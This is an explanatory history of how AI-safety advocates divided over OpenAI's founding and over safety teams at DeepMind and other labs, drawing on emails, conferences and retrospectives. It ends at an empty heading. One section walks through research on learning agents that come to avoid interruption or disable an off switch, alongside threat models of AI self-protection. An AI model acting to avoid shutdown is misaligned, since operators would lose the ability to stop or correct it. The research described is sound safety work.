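# How AI safety advocates divided over OpenAI's founding and over safety teams inside AI companies, 2010–2023

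## The two positions and the field before December 2015

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its founders presented it as a way to make sure advanced artificial intelligence would benefit everyone. Some of the people who had worried longest about advanced AI thought the launch was a disaster because it added a competitor to a race they had hoped to prevent. Others who shared these worries took jobs there or helped fund it. Their disagreement goes back to about 2010, when the founders of an earlier company, DeepMind, set out to build general-purpose AI. The two sides disagree about whether safety researchers should work inside the companies building the technology, or whether doing so helps those companies advance it.

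The debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A "lab" in this debate is any company or nonprofit that builds leading AI systems. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, while capabilities research tries to make them able to do more, whatever people use them for. The two kinds of research overlap, since a system that does what its users intend is also a better product.

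### Why some people expected AGI to be dangerous

Concern about AI safety is older than any organisation devoted to it. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, includes a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the moral consequences of automation and a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

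By about 2010, the argument was roughly that developers have to give a system some objective, and whatever they write down or train into it will match what they want only approximately. In a weak system the mismatch causes irritating mistakes, but a very capable system may find ways of meeting the objective that nobody would have accepted. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2003 with an imaginary machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro added that almost any goal gives an advanced system reason to gather resources and to protect itself, since it can do little for its goal once switched off. A machine that is neither malicious nor conscious could behave this way, but only if developers fail to get the objective close enough and then fail to notice and correct the error while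 the system is still weak enough to correct.

How much time they would have for corrections depends on how fast AI moves from weak to far beyond human ability. Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one, and he called this process an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, tried to make the idea precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that the key issue is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", which is how much further ability a machine gains when it uses its current ability to improve itself.

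A toy calculation shows why the return matters. Suppose one unit of improvement lets the machine find *k* further units, and each of those yields *k* more. The total gain is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is below one, the sum levels off at 1/(1 − *k*), so with *k* = 0.5 the machine ends up with twice its first gain. If *k* is one or more, the sum grows without bound, at a pace that depends on how long each round takes. Real systems would run into limits that the formula leaves out, and nobody in 2015 had a good estimate of *k*.

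A hard takeoff is a sudden jump from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability, while a slow takeoff is a rise spread over years. A slow takeoff need not come later than a hard one. In a slow takeoff, AI would transform the economy before it surpassed people at everything, and engineers would have a series of moderately dangerous systems to practise on. In a hard takeoff, their methods would have to work the first time, on a system unlike any they had tested. People's views on takeoff speed largely determine what they think of safety teams at labs.

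### The case for safety work inside labs, and the case against

In this report, "beneficial-AI advocates" are people who thought that safety research could secure a good outcome and who welcomed it inside labs. "MIRI-aligned critics", named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, are people who held that labs such as OpenAI raise the risk they were meant to reduce. These labels are for analysis and don't refer to groups that people joined. Before December 2015, hardly anyone had to choose between the two positions.

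The advocates' reasoning, put as a chain of premises, goes like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not people worried about safety take part.
2. The builders' choices will decide how much care goes into it, and they will choose better with safety researchers on the staff.
3. Research on real systems teaches more about alignment than theory does, and the labs have the most advanced systems.
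4. So people who want AGI to go well should work at labs, or support those who do.

The case for participating in AI development depends mostly on the claim that somebody will build AGI anyway. That claim is plausible for a single researcher deciding whether to accept a job, since the lab will probably hire someone else. It is much less obvious for the founders of a new lab or for a large donor, whose decisions change how many groups are trying to build AGI and how soon they succeed. The case also relies on safety staff influencing a lab's choices, which they can do only while its managers listen to them or fear losing them.

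A participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, an online debate held about six years after OpenAI's launch, argued bluntly for learning from real systems. Researchers discover whether they know what they are talking about by pushing the technology forward, the participant said, and those who study safety without doing so can get lost in an "ivory tower". This argument is persuasive if takeoff is slow, but if takeoff is hard, success with weak systems may be poor evidence about the system that matters.

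The critics start from how little anyone knows:

1. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI, and finding out will take a long time.
2. Each new competitor removes some of that time. It brings in more money and talent, and it feeds a race, in which every developer cuts precautions for fear that another will finish first.
3. Safety researchers who join a competitor lend it their talent and their good name, which help it to recruit and to raise funds.
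4. So safety staff can add to the danger that they joined the lab to reduce.

The premise about time was published well before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether a poorer, slower world might be safer ("FAI" is Friendly AI, his older term for aligned AI). He argued that many people can advance AI in general by working in parallel, while safe AI depends more on long sequences of ideas in which each step builds on the one before. Extra people would therefore help safe AI less, and extra years would help it more. Faster growth adds people and money but brings the deadline closer, which he thought would help unsafe AI more. He wrote that he would prefer a deadline in 2055 to one in 2035.

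Readers disputed this at the time and later. The essay *Economic growth and parallelization of work* grants Yudkowsky's other assumptions but objects that growth should make work in any given area less parallel, which would favour projects that need long sequences of thought. A later forum exchange, *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, points to an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the underlying contrast between the two kinds of research. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument was about the whole economy. Applying it to a new lab takes only a small further step, because a well-funded competitor also speeds up capabilities work, and does so more directly than general prosperity.

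A second lab may do harm even if it makes no discoveries. Another participant in the debate about OpenAI argued that two leading labs are much harder to coordinate than one, which makes an agreement to slow down near the end less likely. The same writer conceded that more labs would plausibly have appeared anyway before the crucial period, which supports part of the advocates' case. Both sides' arguments depend on an estimate of how many serious AI developers there would have been, and when, if people concerned about safety had stayed out.

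People in both camps could endorse differential progress, the aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities, but they disagreed over whether a safety researcher at a lab helps achieve that aim. Someone could also accept most of the critics' premises, including the need for time, and still think that people inside a lab are best placed to slow it down when slowing down matters.

### The people and their research programmes

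Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI itself, so the organisation that later objected most strongly to new AGI projects began as one. Over the following years, its emphasis moved to reducing the risk from other people's AI. Nate Soares became its executive director at the start of June 2015. In a question-and-answer session that month, *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, he described MIRI's focus as the technical problems of long-term AI safety.

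Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, led the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he had co-founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard AI textbook. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for concern about AI to a wide audience.

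Holden Karnofsky led the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that came out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. He had known MIRI's arguments since 2007 but gave them little weight for years, because few people with relevant expertise endorsed them and because he thought advanced AI might work as a tool that answers questions rather than as an agent with its own goals. By 2015 he had come to see the risk as important, but he still did not accept MIRI's claim to be the best place to work on it. Christiano was a graduate student at Berkeley. Dario Amodei had trained as a physicist before moving into machine learning. He later led research at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a rival lab, in 2021.

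Judging by what they did after 2015, Karnofsky and Amodei belong fairly clearly with the advocates. Yudkowsky and Soares belong with the critics. Several others don't fit neatly into either group. Russell worked at a university and became an official research adviser to MIRI in the summer of 2015. Christiano wrote papers with MIRI researchers before he worked at OpenAI. Bostrom supplied arguments to both groups. Soares noted in July 2015 that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who would soon co-found OpenAI, readily cited *Superintelligence* as a guide.

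The camps also came to disagree about what alignment research should involve. MIRI's programme, agent foundations, is mathematical research into what a reliable reasoning agent is, independent of current AI methods. One of its problems is how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove or refute. Another is how an agent can reason about another agent as powerful as itself, when each would have to predict the other's predictions. MIRI researchers expected that only a small share of possible AGI designs could be aligned at all, and they wanted the theory in place before anyone arrived at a design by trial and error. Christiano's programme, which he named prosaic alignment in 2016, begins from the possibility that developers will build AGI with existing machine-learning methods and without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.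 Alignment techniques would then have to work on such systems, so researchers should develop them on today's versions. Agent foundations needs mathematicians and time, but prosaic alignment needs large models and the computers to train them, which drew its researchers towards the labs apart from any argument about strategy.

### The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and the grants

In January 2015 nearly all these people were still part of one programme, the last that the two sides shared. It began with a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the record kept by the organisers at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), shows how closely labs and critics then mixed. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the scientific organising committee with Russell and Tegmark. FLI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)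 and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn provided the money and organisational support. The organisers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to share anyone's statements without permission.

The programme covered economics, law, and how and when someone might create human-level AI. Bostrom and Musk gave talks at a Sunday afternoon session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Soares, Christiano and Ilya Sutskever, then a Google researcher and later a co-founder of OpenAI, also attended the conference. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Soares recalled that he had arrived ready to answer people who denied there was any serious risk, but found that attendees quickly agreed that hard problems lay ahead. He called the meeting a turning point.

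Within days, an open letter followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It called for more research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document set out research directions from computer security to law and drew heavily on MIRI's earlier work. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reports more than 70 initial signatories, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's founders. The total later passed 11,000.

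The letter's wording helps explain how so many people could sign it, whether they hoped to build AGI soon or hoped for decades of delay. It treats progress in AI as welcome, with the end of disease and poverty among the possible rewards, and calls for safety research to accompany that progress. It contains no request to slow down, no warning about competition between developers and no view on where safety researchers should work.

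Funding followed almost immediately. On 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a grants programme run by FLI, most of it for technical research. Musk said he donated after seeing leading AI researchers agree that safety was important. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) reported that FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants on 1 July. FLI planned to award them about $7 million and hold back a further $4 million for whatever looked most promising later.

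The grants went to both styles of research. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received support for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and three other projects concerned AI that learns what people prefer by observing their behaviour. By Soares's figures, MIRI's direct share was $300,000, a little over 4 per cent of the July total, while Bostrom received $1.5 million for a centre to study the geopolitics of AI. Soares counted fewer than five people working full-time on alignment a year earlier, so even $300,000 was a considerable sum for the field.

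In the announcement, Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to maximise acceleration, but steering also needs attention once the rocket gathers speed. The comparison worked well as a slogan for a joint programme, but it took the acceleration for granted. Yudkowsky had argued two years earlier that faster progress was itself the problem, because learning to steer AI takes longer than learning to build it.

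Little of this tension shows in what the organisations published that year. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, congratulated Soares on behalf of FLI and called MIRI "our friends". In July, Soares reported that MIRI was building relationships with industry groups, including DeepMind. He was writing just before a fundraiser and had good reason to sound cheerful, and MIRI, with a research staff of three, was in a poor position to quarrel with the rest of the field. Even so, the critics' case against labs was not yet MIRI's public position in the summer of 2015, and some of its staff still hoped to persuade AI developers by talking to them.

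## DeepMind and its first safety researchers, 2010–2016

DeepMind was the AI developer that MIRI's staff had known longest. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build AGI, and they met their first large investor through Yudkowsky.

### Founders, investors and the sale to Google

Legg came from a circle of people who feared AGI. He was an early participant in LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky started, and had given talks warning about AGI before he co-founded DeepMind to build it, as Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, worked on its safety team and later moved to OpenAI.

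In 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, Legg gave LessWrong an interview that NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes as very candid about the risks. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe people out, he answered that it might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent and that nobody had a good estimate. At the end of that year he repeated his forecast for human-level AGI, which he was trying to build, with 2025 as the single most likely date.

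Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel in 2010, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile. Hassabis had prepared for a year. At a party in Thiel's house, he talked about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, Business Insider reports. The introduction suggests that in 2010 Yudkowsky saw no need to keep people who wanted to build AGI away from a rich investor, though it doesn't prove that he approved of DeepMind's plans.

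Jaan Tallinn, who later helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, also invested in DeepMind. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Tallinn publicly warned about the kind of AI DeepMind hoped to build. In August 2011 he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that he had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to humans, and that he feared it would wipe them out. A blogger in the audience reported the talk in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011).

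According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Thiel liked the company in 2010 partly because backing it was a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he thought it was too expensive and too mainstream, and he stopped investing. The founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 because they were short of money.

As a condition of the sale, DeepMind's founders asked Google for an ethics board to oversee how it used their technology. Google agreed but never published the members' names. Press reports years later described one meeting, held in August 2015 at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which Musk attended. No second meeting is publicly known, and by December Musk was backing a competitor, OpenAI. The board could have addressed a weakness in the beneficial-AI advocates' case, that safety staff have influence only while managers choose to listen. An outside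 body backed by a contract would not have depended on managers' goodwill. There is no public evidence that the board ever approved or refused anything.

People at DeepMind were working on safety before the company had much of a safety team. By Ngo's account, Legg had only recently founded the technical AGI safety team when Ngo arrived in 2018. Its early researchers included Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences with Legg and OpenAI researchers, and Victoria Krakovna, who had congratulated Soares on FLI's behalf in 2015. In 2016 the work still depended on a few individuals and their links with Oxford, and those links led to one of DeepMind's first safety results.

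### Why a learning agent may avoid its off switch

A reinforcement-learning agent improves by trial and error. It estimates how much reward each action leads to, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates as rewards come in. If a person sometimes stops it halfway through a job, it collects less reward in the situations where that happens, so its estimates for those situations fall and it begins to avoid them. If disabling the off switch prevents further interruptions, the estimate for that action rises. Omohundro expected such self-protection from advanced systems, but a much simpler learner can behave the same way without any concept of an off switch.

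In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for a way to prevent this. Orseau worked at DeepMind, and Armstrong worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and was a research associate at MIRI.

Their example is a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent walking out, carrying is now worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. The operator only wanted to keep it dry, but the interruptions changed the task it was learning.

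Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data, an obvious remedy, is likely to introduce its own bias. For instance, if the operator steps in mainly when a trip is going badly, the remaining data will consist of good trips and the robot will overrate going outside.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" begins by redefining interruption. When an operator picks the robot up, the robot's data show a failed attempt at carrying. In the paper's scheme, the operator's signal temporarily controls the robot's actions, so that it walks indoors by itself. The learning algorithm then processes this as if the robot had decided to do something else.

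The formal version uses two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The agent's own policy is π, and the interruption policy might be "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff". At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × *I* and π otherwise, where *I* represents the call to interrupt and θ is the probability that the call takes effect. θ rises towards 1 over time but has to stay below 1 while the agent is learning, because an agent that people always stop at the same point never learns what lies beyond it. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions, some such schedule for θ lets π approach the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

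One of their proofs includes a small example of how an agent can fail this test. The agent starts in the first of two rooms, where it can earn 0.9 by staying or 1 by moving to the second. In the second room, its best action earns 1, but an interruption forces it to take a different action that earns nothing. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

Without interruptions, the agent should always take the larger reward, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 2, while staying in the first room comes to only 1.8. If the operator interrupts half of the agent's visits to the second room, moving there still earns 1 at once, but the next reward arrives only half the time and counts half as much, so it adds ¼. Everything after that adds at most ½, so the total is at most 1.75. An agent that treats interruptions as part of its task will therefore stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it.

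Whether a learning agent falls into this trap depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that differ in just this respect. After each step, both move their estimate for the last action some way towards a target:

target = reward just received + γ × estimated value of the next action

The discount γ is ½ in this example. Q-learning uses the best available next action, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the one the agent takes.

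Both agents start with the estimates that would be correct without interruptions. In the second room, the best action is worth 2 and the forced action is worth 1, since it earns nothing now and half of 2 later. Q-learning's target for moving to the second room is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, whether or not the operator interrupts. Sarsa's target is also 2 without an interruption, but 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 with one. If the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's average target is 1.75. This is below 1.8, so the Sarsa agent learns to stay in the first room, while the Q-learning agent keeps moving to the second.

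Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with one change. After an interruption, the modified algorithm computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced. As the agent explores less and that policy settles on the best action, the target returns to 2.

They also extend the result to an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They present it as a counter-example to Omohundro and Bostrom's concern that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down.

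### What the result does not cover

"Safely Interruptible Agents," by Orseau and Armstrong, assumes that a button for stopping an AI already exists and proves theorems about how repeated use of it affects an agent's learning. Newspapers nevertheless described the work as Google's "big red button" for stopping a dangerous AI.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also assumes that the designers have given the agent a correct reward function. The fear that motivated the field was that designers would get the objective slightly wrong, and safe interruptibility doesn't help with that. In one way it makes the operator's job harder, because the agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again and so doesn't learn why it was stopped. An operator who halts a robot because it is doing harm will have to halt it each time it does so, until someone corrects the reward.

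The guarantee holds only in the long run. The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. These assumptions fail if the agent can break itself or kill someone, because it cannot then return to every earlier situation. The proofs also use a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation, whereas DeepMind's Atari-playing program used a form of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

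In the meantime the button can fail, because θ must stay below 1. After a million steps, Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of interruptions under the schedule they use for it. The failure rate can be lower for Q-learning, but it can't be zero while the agent is learning, which makes the button hard to accept as an emergency stop.

Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that they don't know whether all algorithms can be adapted easily, and they mention policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, as an unclear case. They also acknowledge that they don't deal with scheduled interruptions. If an agent knows that it will be off from two until three every night, its operators would want it to leave its work in good order first, but an agent that ignores all future interruptions has no reason to do so.

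MIRI's June 2016 notice *New paper* presents the result as addressing one part of a larger problem called corrigibility. A corrigible agent recognises that it may be flawed and helps its operators to maintain, improve or replace it. A safely interruptible agent has no incentive to disable its off switch to avoid interruptions, but it also has no incentive to protect the switch, and might wreck it by accident or because it was in the way. An earlier paper by Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Benja Fallenstein had tried to make agents indifferent to changes in their goals, whereas Orseau and Armstrong tried to make them indifferent to interventions in their everyday behaviour.

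The paper gives little support to the claim that safety researchers learn most inside labs, because its proofs required neither large computers nor access to DeepMind's systems, and one of its two authors worked at a university. It is better evidence that a lab would pay someone to work on a problem that MIRI cared about.

### How people judged DeepMind at the time

By 2016, advocates could cite several signs that DeepMind took AI safety seriously. One founder had named AI as the century's greatest risk, and all three founders had taken part in the Puerto Rico conference and signed the open letter. The company had also published safety research with Oxford.

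MIRI's public tone was as friendly as it had been in 2015. Six months after OpenAI's launch, it welcomed the interruptibility paper as "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility. MIRI's staff may have been more critical in private, since an organisation hoping to influence a lab has reason to be polite to it.

Critics could also have tolerated DeepMind without trusting it. If racing is the main danger, one dangerous project far ahead of the rest is less alarming than several close together, because the leader can stop to take care without losing its place. This argument assumes that the lead is long, that the people in charge will use it to work on safety and that the company's owner will let them. After 2014 the owner was Google, and the ethics board was the main public sign that anyone had planned for whether the owner would allow this. It's hard to say how many people held this view at the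 time. The participant in the online debate who made a similar point about coordinating two labs did so about six years after OpenAI's launch, when regret about a second lab could easily have improved DeepMind's reputation.

Public criticism of AI labs by people close to MIRI may have begun with OpenAI, and it is unclear whether any of them publicly objected to DeepMind before 2015. Yudkowsky's 2013 argument was about economic growth, though it applies to DeepMind as much as to any later lab. Ngo writes that the alignment community rarely criticised AGI companies until recently, and that there were very few public discussions of the subject before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. One of the most notable he lists is the blogger Scott Alexander's objection to OpenAI. Ngo's account is consistent with criticism having begun with OpenAI, but he was not searching for early complaints about DeepMind,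 and some may well exist.

The harshest known judgements of DeepMind from these years come from the people who set up its competitor, OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". Both emails were private at the time and appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk and Altman were worried about who would control AGI and responded by starting another lab.

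### Later accounts of the safety team's influence

Ngo recalls in a retrospective that by 2018 Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Besides the safety team, Legg had founded a secretive "AGI team", which some of Ngo's friends at the company called the "danger team". It trained AIs to control characters in simulated worlds. Both teams took AGI far more seriously than the rest of DeepMind did, and both had trouble recruiting. The safety team mainly hired people without a conventional background in machine learning. It doesn't seem to have had much power to restrain the company, and Legg was trying to speed up AGI with his other team.

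The critics' strongest evidence concerns Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who came to DeepMind from OpenAI. DeepMind's leaders had paid little attention to language models. Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the physical world. Irving replied that language contains the knowledge of people who do have such experience. In a passage Ngo quotes, Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance" and that his message to his new colleagues was that they needed to do better. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, which Ngo considers important for the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

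Ngo writes as a disillusioned participant, and he was at DeepMind for only part of this story. The *Book review* of Mallaby's history supports him on one point, since it also says DeepMind underestimated the benefits of larger models around 2019 and fell behind for a time. A safety researcher helped it catch up, but it is less clear how much difference he made, because OpenAI's success would probably have pushed DeepMind towards language models soon anyway.

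A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, replied to Ngo with evidence for both sides. According to this person, managers told researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss the subject as science-fiction alarmism, and to add that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because it had a team of experts working on it. Critics had warned that labs would benefit from the good reputation of their safety staff, and DeepMind was using its safety team to dismiss the concern that had led many of them to join. But the former employee also says that the resistance came from middle managers, not from the top, and that months of internal pressure changed the policy. The safety team could then publish more, and the arrival of senior people, including Irving, helped make safety work respectable inside the company.

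Irving later left for the British government's AI safety institute. In a statement that Ngo quotes, he wrote that technical safety work in labs both improves safety and speeds up AI progress. He still thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

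## The launch of OpenAI in December 2015

OpenAI grew out of an email that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups, and Musk had promised most of the money for FLI's safety grants four months earlier. Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made much of the founders' private correspondence available to compare with their public statements.

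### What the founders wrote to each other

In a 25 May email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. He asked Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC, and expected to attract many of the 50 or so best researchers. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that staff earn start-up-style rewards if the project worked, and he said the project would support regulation. Musk answered two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

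Altman shared the beneficial-AI advocates' premise that somebody would build AGI anyway. To justify a new lab, he also had to assume that it would do better with AGI than Google would, and that its existence wouldn't make Google hurry. In the released messages from the next nine months, the founders returned several times to whether the lab would do better than Google, but never discussed whether it would make Google hurry.

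Altman set out a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people held the power of AI. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when it was unclear what would be good for the world. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He didn't address the tension between spreading power widely and letting five people decide what to do with it.

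Altman proposed paying researchers a competitive salary and giving them shares in YC's start-ups. Their gains then wouldn't depend on what they built, which he hoped would remove some of the conflict of interest. He and Musk had also discussed a letter on AI regulation. Altman suggested holding it until the lab was under way, then releasing it as the view of someone who was building AI himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

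Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan for a competing lab when he attended the meeting of DeepMind's ethics board that August.

On 20 November, Altman told Musk about the most concrete safety measure in the correspondence. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The rule would have restricted what the lab released but not what it built. Musk didn't comment on the rule. He wanted the lab to be independent of YC, thought that YC shares confused people's incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the beginning.

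Two days later Greg Brockman, soon to be chief technology officer, sent Musk a draft of the announcement. He hoped the group would enter the field as a neutral party and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He also thought neutrality was the best way to become a leading research institution, so the ideal and the ambition were already hard to separate. Musk liked the draft but wanted it to give a much larger figure than $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

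The donors gave far less than they had pledged. PC Gamer's *OpenAI fires back at Musk lawsuit* reports OpenAI's figures of less than $45 million from Musk and about $90 million from everyone else, under 14 per cent of the pledge in total. OpenAI has an interest in making Musk's share look small, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes its lawyer pressing him on the subject at the trial. But the size of the published pledge, which Musk had chosen by looking at what competitors spent, could affect recruits and rivals in 2015 whether or not the money ever arrived.

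On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman wrote that he had heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project. He said DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at NIPS, a machine-learning conference in Montreal, and asked whether he could raise everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Ilya Sutskever, the Google researcher they wanted as research director, had given a firm yes. Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that larger organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that they had right on their side.

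Altman was repeating what he had heard, and DeepMind's side is missing. A February 2016 email from Brockman provides some support for his account. It listed rival salaries, including a DeepMind offer of $250,000, with no date given, to a recruit named John, probably the founding member John Schulman. Brockman also wrote that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered another founder about $1.25 million, so DeepMind was not the only bidder or the highest. OpenAI had originally offered its founding team $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 and asked them to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers.

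Musk's messages became more anxious after the launch. On 19 February he wrote that there was probably a more than 10 per cent chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" within two or three years. He said it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and asked for a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Three days later, when Brockman asked how much to offer new recruits, Musk told him to offer more, because without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and attributed to it a philosophy of "one mind to rule the world".

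### How far this was a race from the start

The founders saw themselves as competitors before OpenAI had a name. Altman named Google in his first message, Musk set the size of the pledge by comparison with Google and Facebook, and the team spent the morning of the launch worrying about DeepMind. These messages are stronger evidence than anything the founders said later, because they wrote them at the time and had no reason to expect strangers to read them.

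This fits Musk's testimony in April 2026 that he had wanted a counterweight to Google, as reported in Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. He said the idea came to him after an argument with the Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "speciesist" for taking the side of humans. By OpenAI's account, Musk had left after its other leaders refused to give him control of a planned for-profit company. He was suing OpenAI when he testified, so he had reason to describe its founding purpose in terms that suited his case, but the emails support his account on this point.

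Rivalry and concern about safety were also harder to separate than the critics' account suggests. Sebastian Mallaby, the historian of DeepMind, told Yascha Mounk that the early talks between Musk and Altman were all about being responsible and being safer than DeepMind. He called it "a competitive safety thing". If each new lab forms because its founders distrust the existing one, concern about safety can produce more competitors, as the critics feared, even if the founders are sincere.

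Competition counts as a race in the critics' sense only if it leads developers to cut precautions. Nobody in the released emails from this period proposes dropping a precaution to save time, though there were few to drop. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing and several problems were unsolved. By then, competition had raised salaries, inflated the public pledge and made Musk impatient for results. The critics' prediction that a new lab would bring more money into the field was already coming true, but their prediction about carelessness couldn't yet be tested on systems this weak.

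The emails have other limits as a guide to motives. Both sides in a lawsuit helped decide which messages became public, parts of those messages are still blacked out, and the founders also talked by phone and in person. Altman wanted Musk as a backer, and Musk was known to fear AI, so Altman had good reason to stress both safety and the threat from Google. It's hard to say how much he would have stressed either to someone else. The messages also don't show what most of the nine founding researchers thought. And they can't show whether DeepMind changed its plans because of OpenAI, which matters more to the critics' argument than what Musk felt about DeepMind.

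The trial didn't settle what the founders intended either. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure. The judge accepted the finding and, according to DW, dismissed his claims.

### The announcement and the first reactions

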